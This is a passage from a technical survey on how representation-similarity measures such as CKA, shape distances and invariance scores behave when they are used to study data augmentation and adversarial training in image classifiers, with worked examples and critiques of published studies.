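The conclusion about depth depends heavily on the baseline. In the worked example, if the two unaugmented networks had scored 0.86 with each other instead of 0.90, the impact would have been 5.8% instead of 10%. All ten augmentations of an architecture share one baseline, so an unusually similar pair of unaugmented networks would raise all ten impacts. Eight of the ten impacts are larger in ResNet-56 than in ResNet-32, which could be due to depth or to an unusually similar pair of ResNet-56 baseline networks. Five unaugmented networks would give ten baseline scores per layer,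 enough to see how much the baseline varies.

The comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch has a different weakness, because the two groups of networks also differ in dataset, design and size. Iceland and Kanan suggest that the early layers of the fine-tuned networks already had useful general features from ImageNet. Those layers may instead have barely changed in any run because fine-tuning used a learning rate a hundred times lower. Measuring how much each layer changed from its ImageNet starting point when fine-tuned without augmentation would help to distinguish these explanations.

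It is also unclear what a given drop in similarity means for the network. Cutmix lowered the similarity of the twentieth convolutional layer of ResNet-56 by 21.16%, and cutout lowered it by 1.99%. Yet when the researchers compared that layer's maps for a picture of a hen, they saw no noticeably greater change from cutmix than from cutout.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a small change chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, each step searches for the most damaging change within a set limit, then trains the network on the altered image. This is similar to augmentation but more demanding, and the changes depend on the network's current weaknesses.

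*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the alterations could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 44.2% of altered test images and 87.6% of clean ones, compared with 0% and 94.9% for the ordinary network.

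They computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network, using clean images. Ordinary networks showed a block structure, meaning groups of neighbouring layers that resembled each other but not the layers outside the group. In adversarially trained networks, this structure almost disappeared, and layers far apart became similar. Stronger alterations during training increased the effect, and widening the network did little to reverse it. The researchers conclude that the layers had become less specialised. They also found very low similarity between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

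They also compared each network's activations for clean images with those for altered versions. In ordinary networks, the similarity fell to nearly zero by the last layer, although up to the first third of the layers barely changed. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. In a third comparison, they tracked each layer through training. The first two of the network's three blocks came close to their final state within about ten epochs. The later layers changed markedly after about epoch 30, when the loss on altered validation images began to rise. The researchers take this as a sign that overfitting mainly affects the deeper layers.

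Later work supports some of these findings. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial training increased similarity across layers under every learning scheme it tested, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. An earlier study used CKA to show that adversarially trained networks resemble one another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) repeated the comparison with other measures and found the same resemblance, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of CKA. Cianfarani and colleagues also report similar results with other measures.

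*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found the opposite, probably because it measured similarity at a smaller scale. It adapted CKA to compare how layers represent small changes around an image instead of how they arrange different images. By this measure, heavy augmentation and adversarial training both made a network's layers differ more from each other, and adversarial training seemed to have the stronger effect. Two layers can represent the same images as similar but respond differently to small changes in each image, so a claim that layers became more similar should specify which kind of similarity was measured.

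### A few images can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a centred representation $X$ and make a copy in which a subset $S$ stays in place while all the other images shift together by the same amount. As the shift grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

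$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images in $S$ and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions the representation uses. Shifting everything except one image is equivalent to moving that image away from the rest, so the formula also covers a single outlier. If the upright 3 in network A moves very far away, the score against the original falls to 0.40. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of ten and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, it falls to about 0.0003, even though 9,999 images have kept their positions relative to each other.

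Davari and colleagues confirmed this on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They shifted the activations for a group of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped towards zero, but a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for just one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but only when the shift was very large.

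Outliers of this kind also occur without being added deliberately. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the block structure of large networks to a few dominant images, which produce one strong direction that many successive layers preserve. This makes the result of Cianfarani and colleagues harder to interpret. Adversarial training may have made layers less specialised, or it may have changed which images dominate and how far their influence extends.

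To check whether a handful of images produced the pattern of scores across layers, a researcher can remove the images with the largest centred activations from every network and recompute the scores. If the pattern changes substantially, those images produced it. Plotting the activations along their first two principal components often shows which images are responsible.

### Strong directions outweigh weak ones

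Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of the principal components of each representation, the independent directions along which the images vary:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

Each $u$ describes how the images are spread along one direction, and $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance in that direction. In network A, the digit direction has $\lambda=16$ and the slant direction has $\lambda=4$. Comparing A with itself squares these values to 256 and 16, so slant accounts for only 6% of the total. This is why network C could lose the slant direction and still score 0.97.

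In real networks the imbalance can be much greater. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the weakest, and compared the drop in CKA with the difference between two seeds. The drop exceeded the difference between seeds only after almost all the components were deleted. Davari and colleagues note that such deletions can significantly reduce the accuracy of a classifier that reads the layer. In a similar test on ResNet-18, *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports that CKA detected the change after an average of 99% of the components were deleted, compared with 90.25% for the paper's own measure.

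A small fall in CKA is therefore weak evidence that an augmentation left a layer unchanged. Flips changed ResNet-50's average score by only 0.12%, but they could have added or removed information in dozens of weak directions without affecting the score much.

CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the noise-free representation and $P$ is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that unequal scaling, duplicated units and redundant features alter the score. In the example above, giving network B three more copies of its first unit would raise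 its score against A from 0.86 to 1 without adding information to the layer. The paper also shows that representations that match by its definition score 1 after a preliminary step removes these differences.

### High or low scores without a change in function

Davari and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy to match a chosen map of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its original outputs. They could make its first and last layers highly similar, all its layers similar, or all its layers dissimilar, and accuracy stayed between 85.4% and 85.5%. They even produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword. In the version with all layers similar, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as their formula would suggest.

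CKA can also be high when layers differ. They compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA with each other, but their filters looked entirely different and were not equally useful for classification.

Ordinary training, with or without augmentation, does not optimise for a particular CKA map, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on the measure in general. Their experiments do show, however, that a CKA score does not directly measure a layer's function. Cianfarani and colleagues find that distant layers are more alike by CKA, but whether those layers function more similarly remains an open question.

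Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity that measure captures. The augmentation study by He and colleagues used a shape distance instead of CKA. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a test on networks trained with different amounts of augmentation. Researchers can also check a surprising score against the network's behaviour. When CKA suggested that more than half the layers of a very deep network were nearly redundant, Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy did stop improving less than halfway through the network.

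### Few inputs and wide layers

Standard CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs and many units, mainly because it includes the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which compares each image with itself. Those entries are large in any representation, so they make even unrelated activation tables seem similar. The debiased version leaves them out and can give values slightly below zero.

The bias raises scores more for layers with more activations per image, which can distort comparisons between layers. In a ResNet for CIFAR-10, an early layer typically has 16 maps of 32 by 32, or 16,384 activations per image when flattened, and a late one has 64 maps of 8 by 8, or 4,096. With 1,000 images, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues give for unrelated random data yields a score of 0.94 for the early layer and 0.80 for the late one. Because the early layer's score has a smaller range, an augmentation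 that changed both layers equally could appear to affect mainly the deeper layers.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates scores. Gröger and colleagues point out that the highest score rises with the number of pairs compared, even if the networks have nothing in common, so deeper networks look more alike. To correct for this, they repeat the whole search after each shuffle of the images and set the calibrated score to zero unless the real result exceeds what shuffling usually produces. When they applied this correction to vision and language models, the growing similarity that others had reported with CKA-like measures largely disappeared.

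Recording only some of a layer's units causes the opposite error. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the usual debiased score is then too low. If both representations have effective dimension $\gamma$ and the researcher samples $Q$ units from each, the score is about $Q/(Q+\gamma-1)$ times its true value. With 100 units from each of two representations of effective dimension 100, a perfect match would score about 0.5. If an augmentation changes a layer's effective dimension, it also changes the size of this error, which could be mistaken for a change in similarity. Recording every unit avoids the problem.

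*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) is an example of careful current practice. It uses debiased CKA on 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and reports that shuffling the pairing of inputs lowers the score to 0.00054 or less.

Even the debiased score has some bias. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance, the size of the difference between the two Gram matrices, whose square can be estimated without bias. The bound on the estimation error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on overall scale, so a regulariser that only shrinks a layer's activations would register as a change. To estimate the uncertainty, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs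 and units together, unless the distance is close to zero, in which case a permutation test is safer.

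## Measuring the size and direction of a change with shape distances

Two augmentations can each lower a layer's CKA with the unaugmented network to 0.8, even though one makes the layer less sensitive to colour and the other makes it less sensitive to slant. The shape distance expresses the difference between two representations as an angle, in a geometry where a change has a direction as well as a size. He and colleagues used it to study how augmentation changes a network's response to ordinary images.

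### From two activation matrices to an angle

An activation matrix defines a cloud of points, one per image, in a space with one axis per unit. The shape distance measures how much two clouds still differ after aligning them as closely as possible. The calculation has four steps.

1. Centre each matrix by subtracting the column averages, as for CKA.
2. Divide each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that both clouds have the same overall size. Call the results $Z_i$ and $Z_j$.
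3. Find the rotation or reflection that brings one cloud closest to the other. The product $Z_j^\top Z_i$ is a table of how strongly each unit of one network varies with each unit of the other. A singular value decomposition of this table pairs up directions in the two clouds and gives each pair a singular value $\sigma_k$, which measures how strongly the two directions vary together. The best rotation lines up the pairs.
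4. Add up the singular values and take the arccosine:

$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\arccos\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k\Big).$$

If the clouds match perfectly, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If they have nothing in common, the sum is 0 and the distance is 90 degrees.

In the example with four digits, the squared entries sum to 20 for network A and 8 for network B after centring. The networks' units already correspond, so no rotation is needed. The inner product is 8 for the digit units and 4 for the slant units. Dividing these by $\sqrt{20\times 8}$ gives singular values of 0.63 and 0.32, which sum to 0.95. The shape distance is the arccosine of this sum, about 0.32 radians or 18 degrees.

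The same calculation puts network C, which lost the slant distinction entirely, 27 degrees from A. This reverses the order that CKA gave, where C was closer to A than B was. The reason is easiest to see when two representations vary along the same directions, with variances proportional to $\lambda^X_k$ and $\lambda^Y_k$. The cosine of the shape distance is then

$$\cos\rho=\frac{\sum_k\sqrt{\lambda^X_k\lambda^Y_k}}{\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda^X_k}\,\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda^Y_k}}.$$

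CKA multiplies the variances, while the shape distance multiplies their square roots. When A is compared with itself, slant makes up 20% of the total in the shape distance and 6% in CKA. Weak directions still count for less than strong ones in the shape distance, but the gap is smaller than in CKA.

### Which differences the distance ignores

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) adapted these distances from the statistical study of shapes. It describes a family of distances that differ in which changes the alignment allows. The strictest version allows only renumbering the units, and the loosest allows any reversible linear change. The version above allows rotation and reflection, so it ignores mostly the same differences as linear CKA.

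Williams and colleagues' main argument for shape distances is that they satisfy the triangle inequality. This means that if two networks are both close to a third, they must also be fairly close to each other. Clustering methods rely on this property, but common similarity measures can violate it. For one measure based on average correlations, the researchers found violations involving about 10% of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of image classifiers. Taking the arccosine of that average removed the violations.

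For convolutional layers, the distance also depends on whether the maps are flattened. Flattening lets the rotation mix positions as well as channels, so two layers can count as identical even if one scrambles the other's spatial pattern. Williams et al. propose a version that rotates only the channels. It also needs fewer images, because its alignment is less flexible and so less able to fit accidental patterns that make two networks look closer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the flattened distance was still rising with all 10,000 test images, while the convolutional one approached its final value sooner. He et al. used flattened layers, reduced to at most 1,000 columns. This limits the alignment's flexibility, but the distances are probably still somewhat too low.

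### Paths, angles and displaced images

For any two representations there is a shortest path of intermediate shapes between them. If $O^*$ is the best rotation and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the path is

$$\gamma(t)=\frac{1}{\sin\rho}\Big[Z_j\,\sin\big(\rho-t\rho\big)+Z_iO^*\,\sin\big(t\rho\big)\Big].$$

In the digit example, B and C are 45 degrees apart. This is exactly the sum of the distances from B to A (about 18 degrees) and from A to C (about 27 degrees). Network A therefore lies on the shortest path from B to C, and the slant distinction gradually fades along that path.

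The direction of a path is a matrix of the same size as the representation. For a path from a reference $Z_0$ to an aligned representation $Z_1^*$ at distance $\rho_1$, the starting direction is

$$V_1=\frac{\rho_1}{\sin\rho_1}\left(Z_1^*-\cos(\rho_1)\,Z_0\right),$$

and the angle between two paths from the same reference is the arccosine of $\langle V_1,V_2\rangle/(\|V_1\|\,\|V_2\|)$. Seen from A, the paths to B and C are 180 degrees apart, since one strengthens slant and the other removes it. An angle of 0 would mean that two augmentations change a layer in the same way, and an angle of 90 degrees that their changes are unrelated.

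Alignment also lets us measure how far each image moved. An image's displacement is the difference between its two rows after alignment. The squared lengths of all the displacements add up to $2-2\cos\rho$, a total determined by the distance $\rho$, and the individual displacements show how that total is spread over the images.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) used this geometry to trace how the representation of a set of inputs changes from layer to layer within one network. In contrast, He and colleagues hold the layer fixed and trace how the representation changes across networks trained with increasingly strong augmentation.

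### Ordered paths as augmentation grows

He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and repeated some experiments with two other convolutional architectures. They recorded layer activations for all 10,000 unaltered test images. In one experiment they added increasing levels of random noise to the training images. In another they confined the noise to a square patch and varied the patch size $C$ and the noise level $s$. All the networks started from the same seed.

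With alignment, the networks in each series lay in order of augmentation strength, and the patch experiment produced an orderly surface whose two dimensions were patch size and noise level. The order disappeared when He and colleagues left out the rotation and compared the matrices unit by unit. Evidently, networks with the same initial weights don't keep the same features in the same units, even when their training differs only by a little noise. Aligned distances also showed structured patterns for cutout with cropping, rotation with shear, and a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet.

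Part of this evidence comes from plots. He and colleagues placed the networks in a 200-dimensional space that approximately preserves their distances, then plotted the leading axes. Two networks that are close in such a plot may be far apart along the axes it leaves out. Williams and colleagues found that embedding the distances directly in two dimensions distorts them badly, while using about 20 dimensions keeps most of them accurate to within 10%.

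A prediction test strengthens the evidence for the order. He and colleagues aligned each ResNet-18 representation with the unaugmented one, flattened it into a list of numbers and fitted a linear model to predict the augmentation setting. They predicted each network's setting using a model fitted to the other networks. The predictions for both noise level and patch size were close to the true values, although the activations came only from clean images.

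However, the networks in this test shared a seed, and the training data usually included the settings on either side of the missing one. The result shows that augmentation strength has a regular effect on activations within one series. Predicting the strength for a network with a new seed would be a harder test. Stronger augmentation can also slow training, and He and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so the order of the networks may partly reflect how far each had progressed. Comparing these networks with checkpoints of the unaugmented network would show whether it moves in the same direction as it trains.

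### Is the change larger than a new seed would cause?

An augmented network differs from its unaugmented partner by some angle, but so do two networks with different seeds. To put the two on the same scale, He and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{aug}}=\tfrac12\left[\rho\big(X_0^{(i)},X_p^{(i)}\big)+\rho\big(X_0^{(j)},X_p^{(j)}\big)\right],$$

$$D_{\text{seed}}=\tfrac12\left[\rho\big(X_0^{(i)},X_0^{(j)}\big)+\rho\big(X_p^{(i)},X_p^{(j)}\big)\right].$$

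Here $i$ and $j$ are seeds, the subscript 0 means training without augmentation, and $p$ is the augmentation setting. $D_{\text{aug}}$ compares networks trained with the same seed but different augmentation, while $D_{\text{seed}}$ compares networks trained with the same augmentation but different seeds. The researchers used three seeds, patches of 12 and 24 pixels, and the layer just before the output. For both ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, $D_{\text{aug}}$ began to diverge from $D_{\text{seed}}$ at a noise level $s$ of about 0.2.

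The formulas alone imply that $D_{\text{aug}}$ and $D_{\text{seed}}$ differ as the augmentation strength approaches zero, although He and colleagues also write that they are equal in this limit. At zero strength, each term of $D_{\text{aug}}$ compares two networks with the same seed and the same training. If training were exactly repeatable and a slight change in the data had a slight effect, $D_{\text{aug}}$ would shrink to zero, while $D_{\text{seed}}$ would shrink only to the distance between two networks trained without augmentation from different seeds, which is well above zero.

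The curves can start together only if networks that share a seed end up about as far apart as networks that don't. This is plausible, since Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny disturbances early in training lead otherwise identical runs to different solutions, and a faint augmentation is such a disturbance. $D_{\text{aug}}$ would then jump from zero for an exact repeat to nearly $D_{\text{seed}}$ for almost any change, however small.

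If so, nearly all of $D_{\text{aug}}$ at weak settings is training noise, meaning the divergence that any small disturbance to a run would cause. The raw distance then greatly overstates the effect of the augmentation. A rough correction is possible if the noise in different runs is independent and the distances are small enough to ignore the curvature of shape space. The squares then add, and the effect of the augmentation is about

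$$\sqrt{D_{\text{aug}}^2-D_{\text{seed}}^2}.$$

For instance, if $D_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.50 and $D_{\text{aug}}$ is 0.60, the effect would be about 0.33. The unaugmented control pairs that differ only in example order provide a direct test of whether sharing a seed helps. If they are as far apart as networks with different seeds, sharing a seed brings almost no benefit in this kind of comparison.

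This is consistent with the ordered paths. An augmentation moves every run in a series in a similar direction, while training noise moves each run in a different direction in a space with millions of dimensions. A plot of the main axes, or a linear model fitted to the whole series, can therefore reveal an effect that is too small to see in any single distance.

The value of 0.2 is less exact than it looks, because the error bars don't come from independent measurements. Three seeds give three pairs, and each network appears in two of them. $D_{\text{seed}}$ also includes the distance between augmented networks. If augmentation makes networks with different seeds more alike, as Mehrer and colleagues found with dropout, $D_{\text{seed}}$ falls and the curves separate even if $D_{\text{aug}}$ stays the same. Plotting the two terms of $D_{\text{seed}}$ individually would show this.

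### Do different augmentations move a layer in different directions?

He and colleagues next trained ResNet-18 with each of eight augmentations at four strengths and measured the angles between the eight paths, which all start from the unaugmented network. The average angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Similar augmentations, such as those that change geometry or those that change colour, clustered to some extent.

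They compare these angles with what would be expected by chance. With 10,000 images and 1,000 columns, shape space has about 9.5 million dimensions, so two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular. Angles of 60 to 81 degrees could therefore indicate that different augmentations have something in common.

Training noise is another possible explanation, because all the paths begin at the same network. If the augmentations had no effect, the unaugmented network and two augmented ones would be three runs at equal distances from one another. The angle at the unaugmented network would then be 60 degrees, or somewhat more because shape space is curved. Real but unrelated effects would widen the angle towards 90 degrees, and shared effects would narrow it. When the augmentations are weak, the appropriate baseline is therefore closer to 60 degrees than to 90. The noise levels in this experiment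 were between 0.01 and 0.04, far below the 0.2 at which patch noise exceeded the difference between seeds.

Measuring the same angle among several unaugmented networks would provide the baseline. Until then, the differences between angles are better evidence than their absolute size. Training noise alone would give every pair of augmentations roughly the same angle, so it doesn't readily explain why similar augmentations cluster.

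For each pair of augmentations, He and colleagues also combined the networks from both paths into an ensemble, which averages the probabilities that its members assign to each class. The ensemble's gain in accuracy over its members' average tended to be larger for pairs with a wider angle. This makes sense, since an ensemble benefits when its members make different mistakes.

Eight augmentations give 28 pairs, but each augmentation appears in seven of them, so one whose networks are unusually varied could raise the gain in all seven. A wide angle may also mean that both augmentations moved the layer a long way, not just in different directions. Comparing predictions based on the angle with predictions based on the plain distance between the networks would separate the effects of distance and direction.

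### Which images moved most

To see what a change consists of, He and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained from the same seed, one without augmentation and one with a 3% chance of turning each training image grey. In both layers they examined, a few images moved much further than average and a few hardly moved. They divided the images that moved most into those that moved towards the centre of the cloud and those that moved outwards. The features of the images that moved inwards had become weaker.

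In the earlier layer, many of the most displaced images shared simple visual features, such as brightly coloured backgrounds and diagonal edges. This fits with greyscale training, which makes colour less reliable. In the layer before the output, the displacements were concentrated in fewer directions, but the most displaced images had no obvious common feature.

This observation rests on one weak augmentation and a judgement by eye. The displacements also contain training noise, since networks that differ only in their seed place individual images differently within a class. A more convincing test would repeat the comparison with several seeds and keep only the images that move far in every augmented pair but not between unaugmented runs. The researcher could then measure the colour saturation of these images to check whether they are more colourful than average.

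### Testing the measures against known differences

Since similarity measures can rank the same networks differently, it helps to test them on networks whose differences are known. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* runs this test on the Procrustes distance, which uses the same alignment as the shape distance. For matrices scaled to unit norm, the squared Procrustes distance equals $2-2\cos\rho$, where $\rho$ is the shape distance, so the two distances always rank pairs in the same order and the results carry over to the shape distance.

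The paper tested the measures by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model. CKA detected the change only once 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer's activations had fallen from 80% to 63%. The Procrustes distance did better, detecting the change at about 85%, but accuracy had already fallen to 70% by then, a considerable loss.

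The researchers then used rank correlation to measure how well each distance tracks differences in performance. A correlation of 1 means the two give the same order, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

| What varied and what the distance should track | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer; accuracy of a classifier reading the layer (QNLI task) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components; accuracy of a classifier reading the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 |
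| BERT: fine-tuning seed; accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-14: seed; accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In tests on 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and altered contrast, 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds differed noticeably in robustness. Distances between the networks, computed on clean images, gave almost no information about these differences. A large shape distance between a network trained with noise and one trained without it is therefore not evidence that either is more robust.

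*ReSi* is a broader benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. One of its six tests checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of augmentation. For images, the augmentation is random noise. The test compares three groups of five networks, one group each for light, medium and heavy noise. A good measure should give a higher similarity for two networks from the same group than for two from different groups.

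The score shows how well a measure ranks same-group pairs above the rest when it orders all pairs by similarity. A perfect ranking scores 1. Of the 105 pairs, 30 are from the same group, so a random ranking would score about 0.29. Each cell gives the score on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then the score on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. VGG is an older family of convolutional networks.

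| Measure | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape distance | 0.71 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.49 |
| CKA | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.49 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.50 |

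Jaccard similarity measures how far each image's ten nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in the other. Aligned cosine similarity uses the same rotation as the shape distance but compares each image's two rows separately and averages the results. Across the ten cases, the shape distance averages 0.64, CKA 0.74, Jaccard similarity 0.86 and aligned cosine similarity 0.87. Aligned cosine similarity does well with the same rotation, which suggests that the rotation is not the cause of the shape distance's lower average. The shape distance may do worse here because it gives more weight to images far from the centre of the cloud, while the cosine weights every image equally.

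These scores don't settle which measure is best for detecting augmentation. The image test excludes one of the noisy groups and all the networks trained without noise, to make the remaining groups easier to separate. It therefore shows whether a measure can distinguish degrees of noise, but not whether it can distinguish some noise from none. It also covers only one kind of image augmentation and only the last hidden layer, although He and colleagues found ordered paths in an earlier layer too.

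The rankings also do not carry over to other kinds of data. Over all six tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. In the augmentation test on BERT with film reviews, Jaccard similarity scored 0.39, which is no better than chance. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests new measures on the same benchmark, likewise describes performance as highly task-dependent. Results from tests with easier distinctions are also of limited help. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests whether four measures can separate families of architectures among 35 vision models, but such families may differ far more than two versions of one network trained with and without rotation.

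The most relevant test uses the researcher's own architecture, layer and augmentation. The researcher can train a few networks without augmentation and a few with a strong version of it, then check which measures separate the two groups despite the differences between seeds. The actual results should come from a new set of networks, so that the choice of measure does not bias them. If Jaccard or aligned cosine similarity detects the change better, the shape distance can still show the direction of the change and which images moved.

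## Measuring how invariant each layer is to an augmentation

A researcher can test whether training on rotated images made a layer less sensitive to rotation by scoring how much rotating an image changes the layer's activations, then comparing networks trained with and without rotated images. Several such scores exist, and their details matter because published studies seem to disagree about whether augmentation makes layers more invariant.

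### Dividing by the distance between images

Altering an image moves its activations by some distance, and whether that is far depends on how widely the layer spreads different images. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, therefore divide one distance by the other. For a layer with D units, the distance between two images is the average squared difference in activation:

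$$d(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(f_k(x_i)-f_k(x_j)\big)^2.$$

If $G(x_i)$ is the altered copy of image $x_i$ and there are N images, the invariance score is

$$\sigma_i=1-\frac{d(x_i,G(x_i))}{\frac1N\sum_{j}d(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The score is 1 if the alteration leaves the activations unchanged. It is 0 if the altered copy is as far from the original as a typical other image, and negative if it is further away.

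We can work out this score by hand for the networks from the CKA example, which have one unit for the digit and one for upright writing. Suppose the alteration is slanting the writing, and the only other image is the upright 8. The formula also counts each image's zero distance to itself, but this hardly matters with thousands of images, so the example leaves it out. In network A, slanting the 3 changes its activations from (4, 2) to (4, 0), a distance of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The upright 8 is at (0, 2), a distance of (16 + 0)/2 = 8 from the upright 3. The score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

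| Network | Upright 3 | Slanted 3 | Upright 8 | Distance when slanted | Distance to the 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| A, all activations halved | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why the division is necessary. Halving every activation in network A cuts the distance caused by slanting from 2 to 0.5, which looks like a fourfold gain in invariance. But doubling the next layer's weights restores the network's original outputs exactly. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, make the same argument for any scaling factor, and divide their measure by the average distance between different images. Without the division, a regulariser that shrinks activations could therefore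 appear to create invariance.

Dao and colleagues used a measure with this weakness. For a layer $\phi$, they add up the squared changes in activation over all images, averaged over altered copies $z$:

$$\Delta=\sum_i \mathbf{E}_{z}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(z)\|^2}{|\phi(x_i)|}\right].$$

They compute $\Delta$ for a network trained with the augmentation and divide it by $\Delta$ for a network trained without it, so a ratio below 1 is meant to indicate that augmentation made the layer more invariant. They don't define $|\phi(x_i)|$. Halving all activations in the augmented network cuts the ratio to a quarter if $|\phi(x_i)|$ is the number of units, and to a half if it is the length of the activation vector, so the division doesn't remove the effect of scale in either case.

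A normalised score can rise either because the copies of an image moved closer together or because different images moved further apart. Kvinge and colleagues saw this when they compared ordinary convolutional networks, trained on rotated digits, with networks whose layers have rotation equivariance built in. Measured by cosine similarity, rotated copies were closer together in the equivariant networks, but the ordinary networks had the better normalised score, apparently because they spread different digits further apart. Reporting both distances along with their ratio shows which one changed.

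### Scoring one unit at a time

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* scores each unit separately. It arranges the unit's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per alteration. The transformation variance, TV, is the variance within a row, averaged over rows, and reflects how much the alterations change the activation. The sample variance, SV, is the variance within a column, averaged over columns, and reflects how much the activation differs between images. The normalised variance is their ratio:

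$$\mathrm{NV}=\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\mathrm{SV}}.$$

A score of 0 means perfect invariance, and 1 means that altering an image changes the unit's activation as much as switching to another image does. With only 385 images and 385 alterations, the score was within 1.5% of its value with 2,304 of each.

In network A, the digit unit scores 0 because slanting never changes it. The slant unit's score is infinite because slanting changes it but swapping a 3 for an 8 does not. Both scores stay the same in network B, where the digit unit is half as strong. Each unit has its own divisor, so the measure does not depend on the units' relative strength, whereas the layer score drops from 0.75 in network A to 0 in network B.

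Averaging the unit scores to get a layer score is also risky, because one unit that barely varies between images can dominate the average. For the maps of a convolutional layer, the paper averages TV and SV over positions before dividing. Averaging TV and SV over both units of network A before dividing gives 0.25, which is 1 minus the layer score of 0.75. The two results match because the average squared distance between pairs is proportional to the variance.

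The paper compares its measure with an older one that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009, which treats a unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold U. The threshold is set so that the unit fires on 1% of inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the share of image $x$'s altered copies on which the unit fires, and $q$ the share of all inputs on which it fires. For a set X of images, the score is

$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac{\text{local firing rate}}{\text{global firing rate}}=\frac{\text{average of }p(x)\text{ over }X}{q}.$$

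If X contains only images that make the unit fire, and the unit still fires on half of their altered copies, the score is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If X contains all images, the ratio only compares how often the unit fires on altered and unaltered images, so a unit that fires on completely different images after rotation could still score 1.

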